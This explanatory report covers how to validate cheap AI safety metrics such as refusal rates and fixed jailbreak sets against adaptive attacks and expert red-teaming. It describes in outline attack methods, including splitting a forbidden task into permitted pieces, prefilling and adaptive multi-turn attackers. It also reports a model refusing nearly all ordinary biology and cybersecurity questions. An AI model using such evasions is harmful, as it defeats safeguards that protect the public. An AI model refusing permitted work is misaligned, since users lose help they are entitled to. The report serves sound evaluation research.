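# Validating Cheap AI Safety Metrics Against Adaptive Attacks and Expert Testing

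## What do the cheap metrics measure, and what do they stand in for?

A large language model learns to write by predicting text from a vast body of human writing, some of which concerns poisons, fraud and breaking into computers. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests or answer them harmlessly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt built to get past such safeguards and obtain what the system would normally withhold. Companies often put further protection around the model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that read the conversation and block it when it looks dangerous. A safety figure can thus describe either the model alone or the whole product, and the two can differ a good deal.

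Developers, regulators and buyers want to know how a model holds up against people who try hard to misuse it. Testing this directly takes a human or automated attacker hours or days. Running a fixed list of prompts through the model and counting the bad answers takes much less work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that their makers had defined in advance. A metric used in place of a more laborious test is a proxy, and the test it replaces is the reference test. Even the reference test finds only some of a model's weaknesses, so a clean result shows only that these particular attackers failed with the effort they put in.

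A harmless example makes the differences between the tests easier to see. Suppose a developer has promised a guild of magicians that its model will never explain how a certain card trick works. The secret of the trick stands in for dangerous knowledge.

### The cheap metrics

The simplest test is a direct request, in which a user asks once, without disguise, how the trick works. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. For the card trick, the evaluator gets a single yes or no, which doesn't show how the model responds when the user asks less plainly.

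Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, contains a recent example. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and measured the share of answers that did not help with the harm. This is close to a refusal rate, but it also gives credit for safe redirections. The share was 94.67% through the API without a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation) and 99.53% on claude.ai, where Anthropic's system prompt includes safety rules. Anthropic ran both tests without its production safeguards. The failure rate was 5.33% through the API and 0.47% on claude.ai, a factor of about eleven, though the model was the same.

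The results also depend on how answers are graded. The new model did worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and it counted many of these answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use.

A refusal rate should be reported with a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model can reach 100% by refusing everything. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe". Anthropic therefore also measured refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and found rates of 0% through the API and 0.34% on the website. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, refused too often in ordinary capability tests. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s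 Benchmark Problems* (2026), the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, and another benchmark's evaluators saw them on about 35% of tasks.

An overall refusal rate also doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues took the share of each kind of request that an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, did not refuse, and multiplied it by how often such requests appear in real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of requests for hateful content, but the estimated rate of unrefused requests was roughly six times higher for hateful content.

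Another cheap metric scores how toxic or harmful the answer is, regardless of whether the model refused. The judge may be a classifier, a language model or a person. This catches a model that says "I can't explain that" and then explains it. But a toxicity classifier looks for hateful or abusive language, so it would pass a courteous, accurate account of the card trick. A harmfulness classifier would probably flag the account, but it might also flag a confident explanation that is wrong. Judges also make errors, which affect the score. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a change of 0.10 percentage points from the previous model on an automated content-safety evaluation, and notes that such results are neither human evaluation nor red teaming (testing by people who play the attacker). Yu and colleagues caution that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

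The third common proxy is the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks. These attacks are static, meaning they are written in advance and do not change in response to the target. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 describes one way to build such a test, which is to insert known jailbreaks into requests the model should refuse. In the card-trick example, the evaluator asks the question using a dozen known jailbreaks, one of them a role-play, and counts how many obtain the secret. The test does not cover jailbreaks that are not on the list.

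Maple and colleagues ran this kind of test on eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They sent each model 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then under eleven known attacks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but three of the larger models gave *fewer* unsafe answers. Those models may have been robust, or they may have failed to interpret the disguised requests. They may also have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, such as any role-play, whether or not the content was harmful. Or the judge may have graded some answers wrongly.

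Fixed sets can also be too similar to a model's training data. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on known prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads for a user. It acknowledged that the test items came from the same data as its training examples, so the scores could not show how the model would handle new attacks. OpenAI took more care with a later model, and in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak set came from an automated attacker that had not been used to produce the training data. But all the prompts were still designed to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI noted that those earlier models were expected to score lower, so the gap between old and new models' scores partly reflects how OpenAI built the set.

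### The costly tests

An adaptive attack uses the target's responses or internals to improve itself. If the target refuses to help with the card trick, the attacking program uses the refusal to change its approach and tries again, until it succeeds or exhausts its attack budget. The budget is a limit on attempts, computing time or money. OpenAI ran adaptive attacks against GPT-6 Astra over multi-turn conversations. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all *n*.

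Anthropic's version for cybersecurity uses a language model without safety training as the attacker. The attacker can make up to 400 calls to the target, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An automated check then determines whether it achieved a concrete goal in a sealed test environment, so nobody has to judge whether a piece of text looks harmful. Claude Fable 5.1 with its safeguards held up about as well as Claude Fable 5.

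Human red teams bring ideas that an automated attacker may lack. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's contractors, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The team obtained no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak (a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain). It reported 11 candidate breaks, one of which turned out on review to be permitted behaviour. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that the policy allows, and in four of these they produced a working attack with help from a second, weaker model.

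A proxy that scores one answer at a time, such as a refusal count or a harmfulness classifier, would have marked the answers in those ten sessions as correct, because Anthropic's policy allowed each piece on its own. A card enthusiast could likewise ask about grips on one day and misdirection on another, then combine the answers to work out the secret.

Expert elicitation is a better test of how useful an answer is. Skilled people try to extract harmful help from the model, then assess the answers. For the card trick, the developer would hire a professional magician who knows which questions to ask and can judge whether a novice could perform the trick from the answers. The magician would dismiss the confident wrong explanation and spot the innocent-looking hint that gives the method away. This work is slow and few people can do it, so it covers only a few topics, and a more inventive magician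 might have extracted more help from the model.

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 neither support nor discredit the proxy, because the proxy and the reference test were run under different conditions. Through the API, the share of harmless responses to direct requests fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1, across 16 policy areas with the production safeguards off. Resistance to the 400-call attacker stayed about the same, but that test covered cybersecurity with the safeguards on.

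### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) commonly means either the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer (per-attempt ASR) or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds (per-request ASR). The two values can differ greatly.

If an attacker tries each of 100 forbidden requests ten times and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is 5%. The ASR per request is 50% if the successes fall on 50 different requests, but only 5% if they all fall on the same five. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, about 40% of requests would succeed at least once in ten tries, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

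Reports should therefore state the attempt budget alongside the ASR. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with prompt injections, and OpenAI reported an estimated ASR of 8.5% per scenario across 15 attempts, against 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. This conversion is only a rough guide because real scenarios differ in difficulty, but a reader who saw "0.6%" and "8.5%" in separate documents could easily think they described two different models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety and concluded that organisations differ in their attempt budgets, judges and assumptions about the attacker, which makes it hard to compare models across reports.

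### Comparing a proxy with a reference test

To check a proxy, researchers usually measure several models or attacks with both the proxy and the measurement it stands in for, then see how well the results agree. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of results follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that they rise together exactly in a straight line, 0 means that they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means that one falls exactly in a straight line as the other rises.

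Rank correlation ignores the sizes and compares only the order. Suppose a refusal test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from safest to least safe, and a red team ranks the same models 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Two neighbouring pairs have changed places. Spearman's rank correlation, the usual version, works from the differences *d* between each model's two ranks:

1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

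A proxy can rank models correctly even when all of them are unsafe. Five models might refuse between 95% and 99% of direct harmful requests, yet a determined attacker might succeed against each of them on more than 80% of requests. If both tests ranked the models in the same order, the proxy would help a buyer who must pick one of the five, but it would mislead an official who took the 99% as a sign that the best model was safe. Agreement across models also doesn't establish that retraining one model to raise its proxy score will improve its result on the reference test, which is a separate level of validity.

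For a yes-or-no outcome, AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose someone scores seven disguises of the card-trick question by how likely they are to work, and then three obtain the secret and four fail. Pairing each success with each failure gives twelve pairs. If the success has the higher score in nine of them, the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75.

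### Who relies on the cheap numbers

Developers use these metrics to compare models in public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the new model refuses more robustly and supports this with a single comparison, in which Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Buyers read such figures too. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* treats the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between models as a factor in procurement.

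AI companies use automated scores to guide training. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and have to choose among them. A red team that needed 74 hours per checkpoint would need 1,480 hours to test twenty, so developers use automated scores to choose. In its guide for developers, Google recommends running sets of adversarial queries against a model to see whether a safety measure has brought it closer to the launch criteria. A group outside the development team then runs separate, more closely guarded evaluations for governance review, usually at the end of a major milestone or training run.

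Developers draw on both cheap metrics and expert testing when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI stated in its *Safety evaluations hub*, a public page of refusal and jailbreak scores, that it uses these results internally as one part of its safety decisions. Anthropic's external testers contribute to its launch decisions. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI judged the model a low risk for malicious use and reported a standard refusal evaluation among its tests for abuse. How much a refusal score should count in such a judgement depends on whether a good result on the cheap test is good reason to expect a good result on the costly one.

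## How do you test whether a cheap metric is valid?

In a validation study, researchers compare a proxy's results with those of a reference test. The comparison takes only a few lines of statistics. The design needs more care, because a study can answer one question about a proxy well without answering the reader's question.

### Designing the study

How to test a cheap metric depends on the decision it will inform. Suppose a developer modifies its model every week and wants to judge each new version by its refusal rate, which takes minutes to measure, instead of by an adaptive attack that takes two days. If the developer wants to pick the safest of several finished models, the refusal rate only has to rank them in the same order as the attack does. If it wants to know whether this week's modification made the model safer, changes in the refusal rate have to predict changes in the attack's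 results. If it wants to certify that the attack would succeed on fewer than 5% of requests, it needs to predict the attack success rate (ASR) itself from the refusal rate, with a margin of error.

The decision determines the unit of observation, which may be an answer, a prompt, a model or a modification. A developer that sends 500 requests to each of ten models has 5,000 answers but only ten models, so any claim about ranking models rests on ten observations. Published figures can obscure the unit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card therefore gives the rate per prompt (1.2%) but not the rate per response, although users receive responses.

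The developer then records the requests, system prompt, active safeguards, attacker, attack budget and judge for each test, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Both tests should cover the same system and the same harms, unlike Anthropic's two tests of Fable 5.1.

The sample should resemble the cases the developer will later decide about. *BenchScope* (2026) compared public leaderboard scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark. The rank correlation was −0.64 among 188 selected models and +0.50 among all 4,576. Someone with only the smaller sample would have concluded that models good at one benchmark tend to be bad at the other.

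The right statistic depends on the decision and the unit. Spearman's rank correlation suits a choice among models, and AUROC suits a yes-or-no outcome for each prompt or answer. For modifications, researchers often report R², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one set of results that a straight-line fit on the other explains. None of these is enough for certification, which requires the study to report the prediction error in percentage points.

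### Levels of validity

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) separates four claims that people may mean when they call an evaluation valid. Schultzberg works at Spotify and writes about product changes, where a cheap automated test might replace an experiment on users, but the four claims also apply to safety tests. He calls the last one trial-level surrogacy, a term from medicine. Intervention-level validity is a plainer name for it in safety testing.

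| Level | Unit | What a safety researcher would check |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | An answer | Does the judge agree with people about which answers are harmful? |
| Cross-system | A model | Does the proxy rank different models in the same order as the reference test? |
| Unit-level | A request, with and without a modification | Does the modification affect the attack's success only through what the proxy measures? |
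| Intervention-level | A modification | Do changes in the proxy predict changes in the reference test? |

The easiest evidence to collect is whether the metric scores individual outputs correctly. Yu and colleagues used a language model to grade chatbots' replies to teenagers in mental-health scenarios, and its grades matched an expert's judgement on 77% of 30 sampled items. But even perfect agreement would only show that those replies were graded correctly. A refusal test with a perfect judge can still rank models differently from an adaptive attack, because the test doesn't elicit the answers that the attack would.

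Agreement across models doesn't establish that a metric tracks the effect of modifying a model either. Companies that spend heavily on safety may produce models that refuse direct harmful requests more often and also resist attacks better, which would make the two results correlate across companies. But a modification that only teaches a model to recognise plainly worded harmful requests could raise the refusal rate without changing the attacker's success rate.

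Schultzberg shows that pooling different kinds of modifications can create a relationship between proxy and outcome that doesn't exist within any one kind. In his example, there are two equally common groups of modifications. Within each group, changes in the proxy and in the outcome are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. One group averages −3 on both measures and the other averages +3 on both. When the groups are pooled, the covariance is 9 and each variance is 10, so R² is 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81, although it is 0 within each group. He regards the usual practice of validating a benchmark across very different models, then applying it to small product changes, as the extreme case of this mistake.

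Real benchmarks show a similar pattern. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a test of biological reasoning, found a correlation of 0.94 between multiple-choice and open-question scores across eleven models. The correlation was 0.96 among the seven open-weight models but only 0.21 among the four proprietary ones. Four models are too few to establish that the true correlation is low, but a buyer choosing among those four would have little reason to rely on the 0.94.

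### What medicine learned about surrogates

Medical statisticians faced this problem decades earlier. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so investigators often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. This earlier measurement is called a surrogate endpoint, and the outcome that matters is called the true endpoint.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. He turned this into two main conditions. The surrogate must carry information about the patient's risk, and once the surrogate is known, the choice of treatment must carry no further information about that risk. Writing *T* for the true endpoint, *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment, the second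 condition is

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

This condition rules out any treatment that affects the patient other than through the surrogate. A refusal rate would fail it if modifying the model made attacks easier on requests that the model still refused when users asked directly.

Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might work for comparing drugs that lower it, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a refusal rate might work for comparing amounts of refusal training but be useless for evaluating an external classifier that blocks only long, multi-turn attacks.

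The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial became the standard warning that a drug can improve a surrogate measure and still raise the death rate. Some heart-attack survivors have frequent extra heartbeats, which go with a higher risk of sudden death. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved two drugs that suppress these beats, encainide and flecainide, because of their effect on heart rhythm (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000, *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*). The trial's investigators selected patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, then gave each of them either the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

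Prentice's second condition is hard to verify, because a small study may miss a leftover effect of treatment. Buyse and colleagues therefore replaced the pass-or-fail test with two estimates. Individual-level R² measures how closely the surrogate and the true endpoint agree among patients, after adjusting for treatment and trial. Trial-level R² measures how closely a treatment's effect on the surrogate tracks its effect on the true endpoint across trials. The trial-level estimate needs many trials, because each trial supplies only one pair of effects, and one pair can't show how the two effects are related.

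They tried the method on four trials in advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients, to test whether the time until the disease progressed could serve as a surrogate for survival. To get enough data points, they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit, for 50 units in all. Trial-level R² was about 0.94 and individual-level R² about 0.89, and they accepted the surrogate. In a trial for an eye disease, they tested whether the change in vision at six months could stand in for the change at twelve. They judged the trial-level R² of 0.69 and individual-level R² of 0.48 too low, even though the surrogate was the same measurement taken six months earlier.

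Schultzberg proves that a metric can be valid at the unit level without being valid at all at the intervention level, and vice versa. Suppose that every modification affects an attack only by changing which requests the model refuses, so that Prentice's second condition always holds. After half of the modifications, the new refusals withstand the attack, but after the other half, the wording of the refusals helps an adaptive attacker work out what to try next, and the attack succeeds more often. The developer then can't tell from a rise in the refusal rate whether the ASR will fall or rise. Conversely, each modification might add some number of refusals and block the attack on exactly that number of requests, but on different requests. The refusal rate would then predict the change in ASR perfectly while failing Prentice's condition.

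High predictive accuracy cannot replace this kind of evidence. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers AI models that predict heart failure from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Such a model could be very accurate in untreated patients and still be wrong about a drug's effect, if the drug changes the risk of heart failure without affecting the recording. A score that predicts which current AI models an attack will succeed against may be wrong about a new safeguard's effect for the same reason.

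Researchers have not agreed on how high R² must be for a surrogate to be good enough. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, note that Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments uses fixed cut-offs, but Weir and Taylor expect context to matter as well. They also describe an alternative, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would predict an improvement in the true endpoint. Schultzberg uses the same idea as the basis of his rule for releasing a change without the costly test.

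### Sampling error and noise

Both tests produce estimates, and the error in a typical ASR is larger than many readers would guess. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5 of 50 requests, an ASR of 10% per request. If the requests are a random sample of their kind, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) = 0.042,

or 4.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method for proportions, runs from about 4% to 21%. (A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies.) If the attack succeeded on 10 of 50 requests against a second model, the evaluator could not confidently call that model weaker, since the difference of 10 points has a standard error of 7.1. Shrinking the margin around a 10% ASR to two points either way would take about 860 requests.

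Those calculations assume unrelated requests, but many test sets contain groups of requests that are rewordings of each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the standard correction, which is to divide the number of requests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of requests in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With 50 requests in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3. The 50 requests carry as much information as about 17 independent ones, and the standard error grows to 7.3 points.

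Errors of this kind also make a good proxy look worse than it is. Let *S* be the true value of the proxy for one model or modification and *Y* the true result of the reference test. The researcher observes *X* = *S* + *e* and *W* = *Y* + *f*, where *e* and *f* are random errors, unrelated to each other and to the true values. Because the errors are unrelated, they leave the covariance alone, and Cov(*X*, *W*) = Cov(*S*, *Y*). They do add to the variances, so that Var(*X*) = Var(*S*) + Var(*e*) and Var(*W*) = Var(*Y*) + Var(*f*). Since R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances,

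observed R² = true R² × [Var(*S*)/Var(*X*)] × [Var(*Y*)/Var(*W*)].

Each ratio in brackets is a reliability, the share of the observed variation that is true variation rather than error. In Schultzberg's example, the true changes in the cheap metric have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1, so its reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For the outcome it stands in for, both variances are 0.09, so the reliability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. The metric explains 60% of the true variation in the outcome, but the researcher observes an R² of only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

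The same formula gives the reliability of the 50-request ASR. If the models' true ASRs have a standard deviation of 6 points and each measurement has a standard error of 4.2 points, the reliability is about 36/(36 + 18), or 0.67. Even a perfect proxy, measured without error, would then have an R² of only about 0.67 against these measurements.

A researcher who knows the size of the errors can subtract their variances to estimate the true R². Schultzberg simulated this with 200 modifications, a true R² of 0.5 and as much error as real variation in each measure. The uncorrected R² averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53, though a single corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17. The correction also requires the two errors to be unrelated. If one judge grades both the proxy and the reference test, its mistakes can push both results in the same direction and make the proxy look better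 than it is.

A judge can get a comparison wrong if its error rates differ between the systems being compared. Schultzberg gives the example of a judge that correctly identifies 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. If a modification changes the model's style and the judge's accuracy on good answers falls from 90% to 87%, a real improvement of 2.0 points appears as a decline of 0.25 points. Running more tasks would make that estimate more precise but no less wrong, so people would have to label answers from both versions to detect the problem.

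### How many independent models?

Studies that compare models often include about ten, because each model needs its own run of the reference test. Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the reference test is 0.8 across ten models. The usual 95% interval uses Fisher's transformation, *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. For *r* = 0.8, *z* is 1.10 with a margin of 1.96/√7 = 0.74 either way. Converting the ends back to correlations gives an interval from 0.34 to 0.95, so the proxy could be excellent or nearly useless for choosing a model. A rank correlation has a slightly wider interval. An observed correlation of 0.5 would have an interval from −0.19 to 0.86. With forty models, the interval around 0.8 would narrow to 0.65 to 0.89.

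Very high correlations have tighter intervals. *OmniVCBench* reports a rank correlation of 0.96 over its eleven models, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.00. It also notes that resampling the scientific papers behind its questions doesn't increase the number of models. Safety researchers likewise can't make up for a shortage of models by adding prompts.

Fisher's formula treats the models as independent, which they often aren't. Developers make many models by further training one base model, and the variants inherit most of its knowledge and weaknesses. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports that the correlation between related models' results was 0.44 to 0.65 for a base model and its instruction-tuned version, about 0.71 for models that hobbyists had merged or lightly adapted, about 0.78 for successive versions in a series, and about 0.90 for checkpoints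 from a controlled series. A study of one model's checkpoints can therefore provide very little independent evidence, even if it has many rows of data.

Models from different developers are not fully independent either. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined the errors of 17 models that answer questions about images. The errors correlated at 0.67 within model families and at 0.53 across them, and the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. That estimate is specific to voting, but it suggests that the number of models in a safety study is an upper limit on its effective sample size. If ten models came from five families and behaved like five independent models, the interval around a correlation of 0.8 would run from −0.28 to 0.99.

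One remedy is to fit the relationship on all but one model family, then use it to predict the family left out. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) did this for methods that estimate a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. Almost all of the methods did slightly worse on an unfamiliar family. These were ordinary capability tests, so a safety proxy would need its own check.

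When the unit is a modification, the researcher may well want to test many changes to one base model. The result then applies to that kind of change to that model, and testing a second base model would show whether it carries over.

### Held-out attacks

The reference test should use attacks that the developer kept out of the model's training, just as a fixed set of jailbreaks should. For an adaptive attack, the researcher should hold out the attack method and the harmful requests, not just the exact prompts, because the attacker writes new prompts each time.

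The researcher should also choose a proxy on one group of models and attacks, and report its correlation with the reference results on another. Suppose someone tries twenty worthless proxies on ten models and reports the best. Each has about a 5% chance of reaching a rank correlation of 0.56 or more by luck. If the proxies are unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

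*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful example of such a design from software engineering. AI agents wrote tests meant to detect known bugs, and language-model judges rated how well the agents had worked. The outcome was whether each test failed on the buggy code, passed on the fixed code, and met two further checks. Neither the agents nor the judges saw the real fix. The researchers also made predictions for each software project using data only from the other projects. When they told the main judge how the submitted test had run on the buggy code, its AUROC rose by 0.103 on identical work. A similar leak in a safety study could make a mediocre proxy look good.

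They also measured how much the score added to what an evaluator would already know. The largest judge had an AUROC of 0.728 on its own, but it added only 0.050 to a prediction based on how the submitted test had run and what the work had cost. For four smaller judges, the researchers could not distinguish the added amount from zero. Evaluators should make the same comparison for a safety proxy. If newer models refuse more and also resist attacks better, a refusal rate may predict resistance no better than the release date does.

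### Chains of proxies

A cheap metric can correlate strongly with the reference test even though that test may poorly represent the harm people care about. Yu and colleagues describe safety benchmarks as proxies of proxies. Benchmark makers turn an abstract idea of safety into scenarios or prompts, then reduce the model's responses to a score. Each step can lose part of the original meaning. If three successive links each had a correlation of 0.8, and each measure depended only on the one before it, the end-to-end correlation would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

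Their January 2026 review found that only 79 of the 210 benchmarks (38%) explicitly based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, outside regulation or societal standard. For 166 (79%), the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate, which counts a mild insult the same as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Most relied on fixed data sets (89%) and on single exchanges with the model (68%). The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise reading the counts as trends rather than exact measurements.

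An established definition of a harmful answer gives other researchers something to check a score against, though it doesn't make the score valid. Without an established definition, a proxy and a reference test can agree closely because both use the same arbitrary one.

### A checklist for reading a validation study

- Identify the decision. A correlation across models supports choosing a model, and it doesn't support certifying one or approving a modification.
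- Count the units at that level. Thousands of prompts sent to ten models still make ten models, and fewer if several share a base.
- Look for a confidence interval. If the study reports only a correlation from ten models, assume a wide one.
- Compare the conditions. The system, safeguards, harms and definition of a harmful answer should match in both tests.
- Check whether one judge graded both tests, and whether people checked its accuracy on each system.
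- Ask who had access to the reference attacks and results before the researchers fixed the proxy, including the people who trained the models.
- See whether the relationship holds within each model family or type of modification, and whether the proxy predicts better than free information such as the release date.
- If the correlation is weak, look at the noise in both tests before rejecting the proxy.

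## Does refusing plain harmful requests predict resistance to attack?

Sending a model plainly worded harmful requests and counting the harmful answers takes fewer resources than almost any other safety test. The direct failure rate is the share of these requests that get a harmful answer. Two studies compared this rate with the results of much stronger attacks on small open-weight models and reached opposite conclusions. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) found that the direct failure rate ranks models in almost the same order as the attacks do. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a low direct failure rate does not predict resistance to attack.

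### Ranking models

Beyer and colleagues tested 33 models, most with fewer than ten billion parameters, on 300 harmful requests. Their reference test combined six published attacks. Together, these used automated searches for text that weakens a refusal, an attacking language model and a library of human-written jailbreaks. The attacks produced 727 prompts per request, and the attack success rate (ASR) was the share of requests for which at least one prompt obtained a harmful answer. An answer counted as harmful only if two separate classifiers flagged it. The test took more than seven million attempts in total.

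The full attack took 1,731 seconds per request on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so 300 requests take six days for a single model. Direct requests took about one second each, or five minutes for all 300.

The team tried two other proxies. Prefilling, which also takes about a second, supplies the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. An embedding-space attack takes about five seconds and alters the numbers that represent the request inside the model, so it requires full access to the model's files.

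Across model families, the direct failure rate had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ASR of the full attack. The other two proxies reached 0.90 and 0.79. Beyer and colleagues also report Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.83 for direct requests, so the direct-request test and the six-day test put more than 90% of pairs in the same order.

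The direct failure rate was much worse at predicting the ASR itself. It was generally below 5%, except in models so weak that the full attack succeeded on nearly every request. Among variants of Llama 3 8B, several had direct failure rates close to zero although their ASRs differed, and the linear correlation was only 0.62. Embedding-space attacks gave a better linear fit, and the best linear correlation in the study was 0.87. A direct failure rate of 2% is therefore not enough to reliably estimate the ASR.

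The 33 models are less varied than their number suggests. Beyer and colleagues list 24 public models, six of them built on Mistral 7B, and made the other nine by training Llama 3 8B further. Even so, a correlation of 0.94 is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval would run from about 0.86 to 0.97 with 24 independent models, and from about 0.54 to 0.99 with only six, one per family.

Some of the ranking was also easy, because any sensible test would separate a model that often answers plain harmful requests from one that almost never does. Ranking the models below 5% is harder. The same two classifiers graded both tests, so their mistakes may have raised the correlation a little. Beyer and colleagues say their result needs checking on other attacks and model sizes.

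### How many requests the test needs

The result also depended on the number of requests. Embedding-space attacks ranked the models better than direct requests did with fewer than 50 requests, but this reversed at 50 or more. Beyer and colleagues say this is because robust models rarely fail on direct requests. A short test often finds no failures, which leaves those models tied.

If a model fails on a share *p* of direct requests, and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 61% with 50 requests (0.99⁵⁰) and 5% with 300 (0.99³⁰⁰). An evaluator needs roughly 3/*p* requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

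| True direct failure rate | Chance of no failure in 50 requests | Chance of no failure in 300 requests | Requests for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Almost none | 59 |
| 1% | 61% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.47% | 79% | 24% | 636 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% | 2,995 |

The third row uses the failure rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai. At that rate, the model would have about a one in four chance of a perfect score on a test of 300 requests.

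Ranking two models requires enough requests to tell their failure rates apart, not just enough to see a failure. Suppose one model fails on 1% of requests and another on 3%. With 50 requests each, the test ranks them correctly 62% of the time, ties them 26% of the time and reverses them 12% of the time. With 300 requests each, it ranks them correctly about 95% of the time. The threshold of 50 therefore applies to the models Beyer and colleagues tested, and they expect it to rise as models become more robust.

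Sending each request several times can also reveal rare failures. Beyer and colleagues took one answer per request, using the model's most probable next word at each step. Users usually get answers with some randomness in them, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated sampling can expose unsafe answers after an initial refusal. Repeats are a poor substitute for new requests, though, since twenty answers about one crime give little information about how the model responds to requests about other crimes.

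### Similar refusals, different resistance

Ma and colleagues studied merged models. To add a skill to a safety-trained model, someone can take a specialist version of it, subtract the original's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from the specialist's, and add a fraction of the difference to the original. This takes almost no computation, and people have published tens of thousands of such merges. Researchers have mostly tested the safety of these models with direct harmful requests.

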